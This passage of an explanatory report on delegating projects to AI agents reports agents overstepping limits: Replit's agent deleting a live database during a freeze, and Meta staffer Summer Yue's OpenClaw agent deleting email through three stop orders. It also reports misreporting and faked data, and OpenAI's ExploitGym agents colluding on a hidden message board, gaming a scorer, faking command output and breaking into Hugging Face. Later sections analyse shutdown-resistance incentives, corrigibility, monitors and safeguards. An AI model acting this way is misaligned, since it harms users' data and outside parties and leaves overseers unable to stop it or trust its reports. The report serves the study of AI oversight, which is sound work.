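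| MMM-Bench | 15 losses from 15 businesses | Set the rules, provided the accounts |
| Steve-001 | Mixed, by Skyfall's own figures | Bought the businesses, approved the main decisions |

The ventures with the best results had the most human help. The help may not have caused the results, since the vending machines and Steve's businesses also had customers from the start. But profit alone is weak evidence of autonomy, because a shop can make money thanks to an employee who stops the agent from signing an illegal contract. A highly autonomous agent can also perform badly. In MMM-Bench, Gemini 4 Neon was the most independent of the three models and lost the most, while GPT-6.2 Astra filed 21 requests for human help and lost the least.

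Suleyman's test allows some human approval, so Steve's arrangement might pass if the profits were large enough. It would not be autonomous enough for someone who wants to set a goal and a budget and then leave.

A tenfold return is also a strange standard for usefulness. An agent that reliably earned 10% a year on $1,000 after paying for its own computing would fail the test badly, yet its owner could run thousands of copies. Conversely, if a thousand agents each tried to turn $100,000 into $1 million, one might succeed through a lucky product while the rest lost most of their money. Repeating MMM-Bench with human founders would show much more about how good agents are at business. The founders would get the same $1,000 and rules, but several months instead of 77 hours.

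## Incidents in which agents overstepped and had to be stopped

The agents in the business trials mostly lost small sums of their owners' money, and people caught many of their worst mistakes in time. Agents have done more serious damage when they had access to something valuable and nobody was watching them closely.

### A database deleted during a freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days building an app with Replit's coding agent. The agent could change the app's live database as well as its code. Lemkin ordered it to change nothing without permission, but it deleted the database anyway. SaaStr says the deleted data included 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

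Lemkin apparently discovered the deletion when he returned to the project. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) quotes a post in which he threatened "hell to pay" if Replit had deleted his database since his last session. It is unclear how long he had been away, but a stop switch would not have helped when he returned because Replit had already deleted the database.

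The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, was impossible. But the rollback worked, and he recovered the data. If he had believed the agent and rebuilt the database by hand, its false report would have done more harm than the deletion. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that, knowing what he knows now, he would have challenged the claim.

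The freeze was only an instruction to the agent, and nothing in the software enforced it. On 20 July the agent broke another freeze, seconds after Lemkin complained online that Replit had no way to enforce one. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began to separate live databases from development databases.

The agent's explanation was that it had "panicked" when its queries returned no data. This is weak evidence, because an AI model's account of its own behaviour can be wrong, and this agent had just been wrong about the rollback. The Stack points out that Lemkin didn't publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders can't tell why the agent ignored the freeze.

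### An agent that kept deleting email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked her agent to suggest which messages in an inbox to archive or delete, and told it to do nothing until she approved. The agent ran on her Mac mini in OpenClaw, the scaffold behind the two rejected research papers, and had enough access to delete messages by itself. Yue noticed the agent's mistake almost at once but couldn't stop it from her phone.

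A screenshot on Willison's blog shows Yue asking at 6:00 pm what the agent was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times, but it kept deleting her emails. She then ran to the computer and shut down its processes. The agent had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Its commands moved messages to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days, so Yue could probably recover most of them.

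Yue had first tried the same instruction on a small test inbox, and the agent had obeyed it. Her real inbox was big enough to fill the context window, and the summary that replaced the older material left out the order to wait for approval. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that Yue called this a "rookie mistake".

The lost instruction explains why the deletions began, but not why the agent ignored three orders that were only minutes old. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that readers told Yue the software has a built-in response to a plain "stop". Her messages were "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". If the readers are right, Yue had a working stop command but failed to trigger it because she typed extra words, as most people probably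 would in an emergency.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark in which an agent must use a particular security flaw in a program to retrieve hidden text. Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for several days.

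Each agent worked with few permissions in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The agents could install software from an internal package store, but OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet and out of contact with one another. But OpenAI left out many of the safeguards it applies to its products, because it wanted to learn what its models were capable of.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the findings of a six-day investigation at OpenAI on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Agents had turned the package store into a message board. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model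 that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

On 10 July an agent found login details for Hugging Face that users had accidentally exposed on the internet. By the next day, agents were running their own code on the company's servers. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* reports that the intrusion involved roughly 17,600 actions and that the models also got into accounts on four public services.

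### Why the agents attacked

Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs are impossible to break into by the intended route. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and those on ExploitGym looked for ways to cheat. The agents that wrote the rejected research papers also had no option to report failure, and they submitted weak work.

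Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task. But they had read a paper about the benchmark and concluded that an automatic scorer would also check how they got the answer. Much of their later effort went into fooling this scorer, which led to the attack on Hugging Face.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. In its classification, 97 sought information about the scorer or access to it, and this was the main aim of about 60. About 30 mainly sought solutions or records of other agents' attempts. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. The investigators had no time to check the classification closely, and they say the two aims, both forms of reward hacking, were often hard to tell apart.

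The attack was also unnecessary, because OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the answer and the agents could have passed days earlier by submitting what they had.

Agents often recognised that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, then treated the message as authorisation. A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a stranger to ask for access to data. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did so.

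Large budgets made the problem worse. OpenAI found that agents using very large amounts of reasoning were the main drivers of the incident. The agent that started the message board handed its notes to another with far more budget left, which then coordinated hundreds of others. A budget limits how much a person can lose in fees, but a large one also gives a stuck agent more time to find a forbidden way around whatever is blocking it.

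### How the two companies found out

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first message for other agents, during training | |
| Late May | Reached the internet | An OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 4–8 July | Overloaded the package store until it failed | OpenAI's security team rebuilt the store, which erased the messages, and evaluations resumed |
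| 8 July | Set up a new message board | |
| 10–12 July | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| 13 July | Turned back to OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face locked the agents out |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in |
| 19 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the evaluations |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, told Hugging Face and announced it |

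OpenAI could have stopped the agents, but it didn't learn about the attack on Hugging Face until a week after it ended. Hugging Face could only shut the agents out, and it did so after most of them, including all eleven main coordinators, had stopped running early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues don't know why they stopped but suspect that an outside process killed them, so the worst of the attack may have ended by luck.

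The agents got deepest into Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company cut them off the following Monday. Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that a serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes on "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

OpenAI had already interrupted the agents once. After the package store failed on 4 July, it paused some evaluations and closed the security hole it knew about. But the people leading the response didn't know how significant the message board was, although colleagues had seen signs of it in May. The agents were communicating again about a day after the evaluations restarted.

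OpenAI's monitors, which scan agents' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, were not running on these evaluations. The company says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI used lessons from this incident to improve its monitoring, so the claim is weak evidence of how well the monitors would catch a different kind of attack.

Logs might not have helped either, because in at least 96 transcripts, agents had made a command appear to return a false result. These were small, obvious tests, apparently meant for the scorer and not for people. But Feng and colleagues' observer can only read the logs and switch everything off, and so depends on the logs being accurate.

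The agents shared private records on their message board and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Hugging Face could replace the stolen credentials, but nobody can undo these disclosures. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data. It has since locked away the research model and delayed some training. Its staff must now pause any activity that triggers a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

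OpenAI set the scope of the independent investigation, which didn't cover the company's safeguards or whether similar incidents had occurred. Wijk and colleagues also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, although agents running on the same model had joined the attack. They caught it making mistakes and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

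OpenAI reacted faster to problems with a model that its own staff were using. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that the company gave to a few employees. The model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed, so OpenAI suspended access, added monitoring and gave users more control before restoring limited use. Those employees were working with the model directly, whereas nobody was waiting for the results of each ExploitGym agent.

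### Poor work that sets off no alarm

An agent can also fail in ways that are harder to notice than a deleted inbox. Before Replit's agent deleted his database, Lemkin had complained that it was hiding bugs behind fake data and fake reports, and lying about a test, according to The Register. It also created a database of 4,000 fictional people. An app full of invented data can look as if it works, so its owner may see no reason to step in.

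Wijk and colleagues had similar trouble with the agents that helped them investigate the Hugging Face attack. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an attacker's use of stolen login details without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive.

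These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, far more than the investigators could check. Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that nobody could have done the work in six days without AI. Anyone who delegates a project because it is too big to do by hand will also struggle to check the result.

A modest drop in quality is even harder to notice than an invented result. On a 20-part project, an agent that gets 80% of parts right would average 16 right, and one that gets 70% right would average 14. But if the parts are independent, the better agent would get 14 or fewer right about 20% of the time. A tester would need roughly 290 parts from each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

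Stopping the agent afterwards would not recover the lost time. Poor work can also mislead people into giving up on a good idea, and they may never learn that it deserved a better test.

### Errors, misread instructions and unintended goals

An agent makes an error when it tries to do what the person wants and gets it wrong. Replit's agent may have made an honest error when it said a rollback was impossible. An agent that misreads or loses an instruction can do a task competently and still break a rule, as Yue's agent seems to have done. An agent pursues an unintended goal when it understands what the person wants but works towards something else. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are an example, since many wrote that the attack was outside their task and carried on.

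Reminding the agent of the instruction is one way to tell these failures apart. A reminder should fix a misreading, but it won't supply missing knowledge, and it may have no effect on an agent that understood the rule and decided to break it.

The test doesn't settle every case. Lemkin says he repeated one prohibition to Replit's agent eleven times in capital letters. That makes a simple misreading less likely, but the agent could have lost the instruction from its context window each time. Yue told her agent to stop three times and it kept going, though it may not have processed her messages before she shut it down.

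People who delegate projects could prevent many misreadings with clearer wording and catch many errors with better tests. Neither measure would have been enough at OpenAI. The agents there already had plain instructions to use only the intended flaw, and the prospect of a strict test gave them a reason to attack.

### Why these cases can't give a rate

Researchers can't use news reports to calculate how often agents overstep, because the reports don't give the total number of incidents or the number of occasions on which one could have happened.

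An incident becomes public only if someone notices it and decides to publish it. Lemkin was already posting about his project, and Yue's job made her story unusually newsworthy. Her post drew close to 10 million views, according to Ahmed. A small firm that lost its customer records might tell nobody. Suppose people run ten million agent sessions in a month and newspapers report two disasters. The true number could be ten, a rate of one in a million sessions, or 100, a rate of one in 100,000.

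Published accounts also contain mistakes. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an international incident monitor, describes "permanent data loss", although Lemkin got his data back. A speaker at a conference in Barcelona said that Yue's agent had deleted her entire inbox, but the screenshot shows it working from a list of messages to keep. A count of severe incidents based on such sources would include too many of some kinds and miss failures that nobody noticed.

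The Hugging Face investigation has much better numbers, but they don't give a rate that applies elsewhere. The 700 attackers shared discoveries and urged one another on, so their attacks are closer to one incident than to 700. OpenAI had also asked them to break into software, given many of them impossible tasks and removed several safeguards. It later built a test of how often a model compromises the surrounding computer systems during ExploitGym. The same model's rate on the same tasks could fall more than a hundredfold with the software and instructions that ChatGPT's customers get.

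## Whether a human with a stop switch can keep control

Nobody knows how often agents overstep, so people who delegate projects to them need a way to limit the damage when one does. The simplest is a stop switch. The strongest argument for relying on one is that a person only has to see that something is wrong and halt the work, without understanding every step the agent takes. A passenger can pull a train's emergency brake without knowing how to drive. A stop switch also stays just as easy to press as agents' work becomes too fast and complicated to check step by step.

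### Who relies on a switch and who rejects it

In a 1951 radio address, Alan Turing imagined people controlling intelligent machines by "turning off the power at strategic moments" (quoted in Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, *The Off-Switch Game*, 2016).

The European Union's AI Act will require that people who oversee a high-risk system can interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar, which lets it "come to a halt in a safe state", according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. They must also be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, override its output and stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much. This gives them far more control than the off-switch that an observer has on Feng and colleagues' scale.

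Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, so the article might apply to an agent like the one that hired baristas in Stockholm. It probably would not apply to an agent that only writes ordinary software.

These rules are not yet in force. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Legislators postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. By October, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management.

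Some experts worry that rules requiring human oversight will create false confidence. One complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see it as a "panacea".

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond constraints set in advance. They see no clear benefit in building one, and they argue that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control. For example, an agent given access to a bank account to buy things could also empty it. Their definition depends on what an agent can do, not on how often it consults its user, so it could include many of today's coding agents.

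Mitchell and colleagues want reliable ways to override agents, along with firm boundaries and tests of whether an agent can break them. They object to leaving a person with too little control. One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems.

The example also shows why a stop switch is weaker than the power to approve. A launch in 1980 needed a human order, so doing nothing would have prevented one, whereas an agent with a stop switch carries on unless someone uses it.

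### Why an agent might avoid being stopped

A switch is useless if the agent can disable it. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain drives, which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in 2012. It has three steps:

- An agent is working towards some goal, such as winning a company's first ten customers.
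- It is more likely to succeed if it keeps running, and if it has more money, computing power and access.
- The same is true of almost any other goal, so agents with very different goals all have a reason to gather resources and avoid being stopped.

The argument applies even if the agent doesn't fear death or have a survival instinct. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine whose only job is to bring coffee. It can't do that job once somebody has switched it off.

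The main criticism, from Thorstad (2026) in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is that something can be useful for an agent's goal without the agent pursuing it. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent might likewise care about obeying its user as well as finding customers. Thorstad adds that the argument doesn't show how much power an agent would seek, and that a catastrophe for humanity would require an agent to seek an enormous amount.

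Gallow, another philosopher, tested the argument with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* and found that even an agent with randomly chosen desires would be biased towards some kinds of choices, including those that leave less to chance and those that preserve its desires. This supports part of Bostrom's claim.

Thorstad argues convincingly against the view that almost any advanced agent would try to take over the world. His argument is less reassuring about delegated projects, where an agent can do serious damage by evading its owner for ten minutes. Thorstad also points out that language models understand morality well. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused. But many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that the attack was out of bounds and continued anyway, so understanding morality doesn't guarantee that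 a model will act morally.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for conditions under which an agent would have an incentive to keep its off-switch working. In their game, a robot tries to do what is best for a person but isn't certain what that is. It can act at once without asking the person, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. Switching off is worth 0.

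Suppose the robot believes an action has an 80% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

If the person always judges correctly, waiting is worth more. The person allows the good action and stops the bad one, so the robot's expected payoff is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision at rate e, whether the action is good or bad. A good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e, and a bad one slips through with probability e. Waiting is then worth

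0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e

Waiting is worth more than 4 only if e is below one third. With a person who is wrong 10% of the time, it is worth 6.8. With one who is wrong 40% of the time, it is worth 3.2, so the robot does better by ignoring the switch.

Waiting helps the robot because the person's decision provides information about whether the action is good. A lightning strike could also switch the robot off, but it would be equally likely to do so whether the action was good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than acting, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

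If the person approves every action, good or bad, waiting for approval is worth 4, the same as acting without asking.

The robot has less reason to wait as it becomes more certain. In the table, the gain and loss stay at +10 and −20, and only the robot's confidence changes.

| Robot's belief that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Highest human error rate at which waiting is still as good |
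|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is completely certain gains nothing by waiting for the person's decision, and loses something if the person ever errs. Sometimes the robot is right not to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

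But these calculations use the robot's own beliefs, which may be wrong. A robot that is 99% sure has equally little reason to wait whether or not its confidence is justified. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a programmer's error in the robot's model of human preferences can remove its incentive to obey shutdown commands, so the switch is least likely to work when the person most needs it.

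Designers could make agents less certain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that an agent with too little confidence in its own judgment becomes ineffective. They also find that the loss is greater when the agent has more actions to choose from, and an agent running a whole project has a huge number.

The game also assumes that the agent loses nothing by asking. If waiting for an answer lowers the payoff by c, asking is worth 8 − 12e − c, so with a 10% error rate the agent does better by asking only if c is below 2.8. An agent whose owner is asleep may lose eight hours waiting for the answer to a minor question.

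Today's agents don't explicitly calculate what their users want in this way, so the game is better evidence of what designers should aim for than of what current agents will do.

### When the agent knows more than the person

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant about the action, but someone who delegates a long project usually knows much less about it than the agents do. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when each side has information the other lacks.

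In one of their examples, an agent has code to delete a person's unwanted files. The code works on only one of two operating systems, the old or the new. The agent knows which system the code is for, and the person knows which system the computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0.

| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5, because the computer crashes |
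| Computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the person can't tell which kind of code it has. Running the code gives an average result of −1 on the old system, so the person refuses there, and +2 on the new system, so the person agrees. Averaged over all four combinations, the payoff from always asking is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The agent can do better by running old-system code immediately and asking only about new-system code. The person still refuses on the old system and agrees on the new one, so the average payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The best policy therefore has the agent bypass the person half the time, even though the two have exactly the same goal and the person reasons perfectly.

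If the agent could tell the person which code it had, the person would choose correctly in all four cases, and always asking would be worth 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an agent can always defer without loss if it can communicate everything it has observed.

Agents on a long project can't do that, because their owner has no time to read it all. Partly improving what the person knows can also make things worse. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the agent should ask less often when the person knows the version more precisely. The better-informed person can handle one kind of code well, but only if the agent never asks about any other kind.

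In these examples, bypassing the owner is in the owner's interest. It is still dangerous, because an owner who sees an agent skip a question can't easily tell whether it had a good reason or made a mistake.

### Designing an agent that accepts shutdown

The off-switch game relies on the agent being uncertain. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues tried to design an agent that would accept shutdown even if it was confident in the wrong goal. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. It should let them change it or turn it off, avoid deceiving them, repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and make sure any agents it creates are corrigible too.

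A simple program is easy to stop, but stopping an agent becomes difficult once it is capable enough to consider disabling the stop switch or talking people out of using it.

One approach is to reward the agent for shutting down when someone presses the button. Suppose it expects 10 points for finishing its project. If shutting down is worth 5 points, it has a reason to keep people away from the button. At 15 points, it has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by behaving badly enough to frighten its owner. To avoid both problems, the reward for shutting down must exactly match what the agent expects from continuing, which changes constantly as the work goes well or badly.

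Soares and colleagues therefore examined a reward that adjusts itself. Whatever the agent does, shutting down is always worth as much as it would have expected to get if nobody had pressed the button. The agent no longer gains by paying to prevent or cause a press, but it now makes its plans as if nobody will ever press the button. This causes two new problems:

- **The agent won't make new machinery stoppable.** Suppose it writes the software that controls the heavy machines on a building site. It won't accept even the smallest cost to make them halt when someone presses the button. A coordinating agent that starts hundreds of workers would be equally careless about whether the switch reaches them.
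- **The agent arranges to be stopped when things go badly.** Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button on tails. An unpressed button would then guarantee heads, so the agent values building the arm at 10.

Soares and colleagues considered the second problem possibly fixable and the first one harder. They concluded that nobody had a satisfactory solution.

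Thornley (2024) shows in *The shutdown problem* that the difficulty affects a wider class of agents. He proves that, under conditions that seem harmless, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent it from being pressed, and that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether it is pressed. He also proves that more patient agents will give up more to influence that outcome.

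This last result matters for long projects because they need a patient agent. Suppose an agent that is shut down would lose one point on every future day, starting tomorrow. If it values each day half as much as the day before, it would give up at most 1 point today to avoid shutdown. If it values each day 99% as much as the day before, it would give up as many as 99. The second agent is much better suited to a project that produces results in three months, but it also has a much stronger motive to avoid being shut down.

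Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that Thornley's proof describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. An agent that prefers to continue may still stop when asked, just as Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone but drops it when told to. A request to stop is also evidence that someone has seen a danger, which should lower the agent's estimate of the value of continuing. In the experiments Thorstad reviews, current models usually accepted shutdown when the instructions were clear, but some resisted.

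The objection works only if the agent cares what people want and the request gets through to it. Thornley worries that nobody can reliably train an agent to care what people want. The request can also fail to get through, as happened when an agent kept deleting Summer Yue's email.

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, suggest giving an AI no final goal except being shut down, so that a dangerously capable one would reveal itself by trying to shut itself down. They argue that designers can keep it from manipulating people into shutting it down. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets out a version of the off-switch game in which the agent's preferences about its task and about shutdown don't affect each other.

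Thornley and others have trained small agents in simple grid games to have no preference between long and short runs. Thorstad points out that such an agent would extend a game from two moves to five only about half the time, even if it could collect more coins by doing so. An owner might accept this drawback for a dangerous project, but probably not for running a shop.

### Noticing and reacting in time

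Even a perfectly obedient agent stops only after somebody tells it to. A switch prevents a harmful irreversible action only if

time to notice + time to react + time for the agents to halt < time until that action

This condition is easy to satisfy for a single agent writing a report, but much harder for a large team. Suppose each agent takes an irreversible action, such as making a payment or emailing a customer, about once every ten hours, at random times. Suppose also that a fault affects all the agents at once, which can happen if they run on the same model or share messages, and that the owner needs 15 minutes to notice the fault and halt them.

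| Agents | Irreversible actions in 15 minutes, on average | Chance of at least one | Time the owner would have to keep that chance at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 2.5% | 31 minutes |
| 10 | 0.25 | 22% | 3 minutes |
| 100 | 2.5 | 92% | 18 seconds |
| 1,000 | 25 | Almost 100% | 2 seconds |

A fifteen-minute response is fast enough for one agent but far too slow for a hundred. The table overstates the damage from a minor fault, because not every action that agents take during a fault is harmful. If the fault makes agents act more often, as when one starts deleting everything it can reach, the damage will be greater than the table shows.

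Faults that affect one agent at a time are less dangerous but more frequent. If each agent runs day and night and goes wrong once every 1,000 hours, a person with one agent has to deal with a fault about every six weeks. A person with 100 agents has to deal with more than two a day, and each time has to work out which agent is responsible.

### Attention over a long project

Agents can work at night and at weekends. Suppose a person works from nine to five, Monday to Friday, and notices every fault immediately while at work. Faults that begin at random times will still go unnoticed for about 15 hours on average, and one that begins on Friday evening can run for 64 hours. The attack on Hugging Face also went furthest over a weekend.

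Supervising for longer hours wouldn't help much if the person stops paying attention. When a project goes well for weeks, almost every check finds nothing wrong, so the checks start to feel pointless.

A monitoring program can watch all the time, but most of its alerts can be false. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and the monitor flags 99% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. About 99 of every 100 alerts will be false. A person who has dismissed the first 98 will probably not check the next one carefully, and in the off-switch game, a person who approves everything adds no value over having nobody there.

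The owner could let the monitor halt agents by itself. This removes the human delay, but each false alarm then interrupts the project.

### The cost of stopping a valuable project

A person who notices a warning sign still has to decide whether it justifies stopping the project. Suppose stopping would cost $20,000 in lost work but prevent $1 million in harm if the warning is real. Stopping is then worthwhile if the chance that the warning is real is above 2%.

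The owner may wait longer to use the switch if other people would suffer most of the harm. If only $100,000 of the loss would fall on the owner, a selfish owner would wait until the chance of the loss reached 20%. That is a reason for regulators to care who holds the switch, and for the holder to be someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the project.

A stop switch is more useful when pausing costs less. If the agents save their work regularly and can resume after a pause, a false alarm might cost $500 instead of $20,000. Pausing would then make sense even if the chance of a million-dollar problem were only 0.05%. OpenAI requires staff to pause after a severe alert unless they can quickly show it is false, a rule that makes most sense if pausing is cheap.

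Stopping the agents can also become more disruptive as people come to depend on them. If agents maintain a program that no engineer understands, nobody can repair it once they are stopped, so the owner may have a working switch but be unable to accept the consequences of using it.

### Halting safely

Stopping an agent in the middle of a job can do harm. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that has begun to construct a building. If it lets go of the heavy machinery at once, it could endanger people nearby. If it first dismantles what it has built, parts of the agent must keep running for hours or days.

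Office work has the same problem. An agent that stops halfway through a payroll leaves some staff unpaid. If it stops while moving customer records between two databases, neither may be complete. An agent that stops while running a café leaves behind food orders, bills and employees who need to know whether to come in the next day.

The owner therefore needs two kinds of stop. The first tells the agents to start nothing new and, by a fixed deadline, to finish or reverse what they are doing and list any outstanding obligations. The second cuts them off immediately, whatever state the work is in. Without the second, an agent could keep working indefinitely on the grounds that it was making things safe.

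The immediate stop should not depend on the agents' cooperation. Yue sent messages to the agent itself, but only shutting down its processes stopped it. To stop a larger team of agents, the owner would need to cancel passwords and payment cards and switch off rented computers. This requires a complete list of everything the agents have opened or started, kept where they can't edit it. Even then, the switch won't stop a program that an agent has started on somebody else's machine.

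### Limits that work when nobody is watching

A stop switch is enough on its own only if the work is mostly reversible or slow enough for someone to notice trouble in time. For other projects, the owner can add limits that halt the work or make it harmless if nobody acts.

| Safeguard | What happens if nobody is watching | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | Payments stop at the limit | Interrupts good work too | Harm that costs nothing, such as a deletion |
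| Approval for irreversible actions | The action waits | The owner's time, and delays | Careless approvals, and actions wrongly labelled reversible |
| Staged budget | Work stops when the current stage's money runs out | An independent review of each stage | Harm within a stage |
| Reversible environment | Agents carry on, but only on copies | Building and maintaining the copies | Leaks of private data, and agents that get out |

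**Spending caps** are the easiest to add, because a bank or card company can enforce them without trusting the agent. A cap on the rate of spending is more useful than one on the total. With a cap of $50 an hour, an agent that goes wrong on Friday evening can spend at most $3,200 by Monday morning. But a cap limits only spending, so an agent with no money can still email a company's customer list to a stranger.

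**Approval for irreversible actions** largely removes the timing problem, since a slow person delays the action instead of missing the chance to stop it. But the 100 agents in the earlier example take about 240 irreversible actions a day. If a person needs two minutes to consider each one, that is eight hours of work, seven days a week. The owner could ask to see only large payments, new contracts and deletions without a backup, but then somebody has to decide which actions belong on the list. An agent could also avoid the wait by splitting one large payment into several small ones.

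Approvals also turn the person from an observer who can only stop the work into an approver whose absence delays it.

**Staged budgets** keep the owner closer to the original role of setting only the goal and the budget. The owner releases $10,000 at a time instead of all $100,000 at once. If the project goes wrong at the start of a stage and each review has a 70% chance of detecting the problem, the owner loses about $14,000 on average before cutting off the money. Smaller stages would also have given the stuck agents that attacked Hugging Face less time. The reviews have to use independent evidence, because agents often report broken work as finished.

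**Reversible environments** leave fewer irreversible actions for a person to catch. Agents can work on a copy of a database, and a person can compare the copy with the original before replacing the original. The owner can also delay emails and payments. A 72-hour hold would outlast an unattended weekend, but customers who want an answer the same day would go elsewhere. Some environments also have gaps. OpenAI's agents, for example, used a package store as a message board.

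The best combination of controls depends on the project. Software is easy to copy, so agents can build nearly all of it in a reversible environment, with one approval before release. A business constantly deals with customers and other outsiders, who can't be copied into such an environment, so its owner will have to rely more on spending caps and on approvals for contracts, hiring and large orders.

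Owners can also test their switch before they need it. Somebody could plant a harmless fault without warning, on a Saturday night for example, and time how long it takes for every agent to stop. If that takes nine hours, the other safeguards have to limit the damage for at least nine hours.
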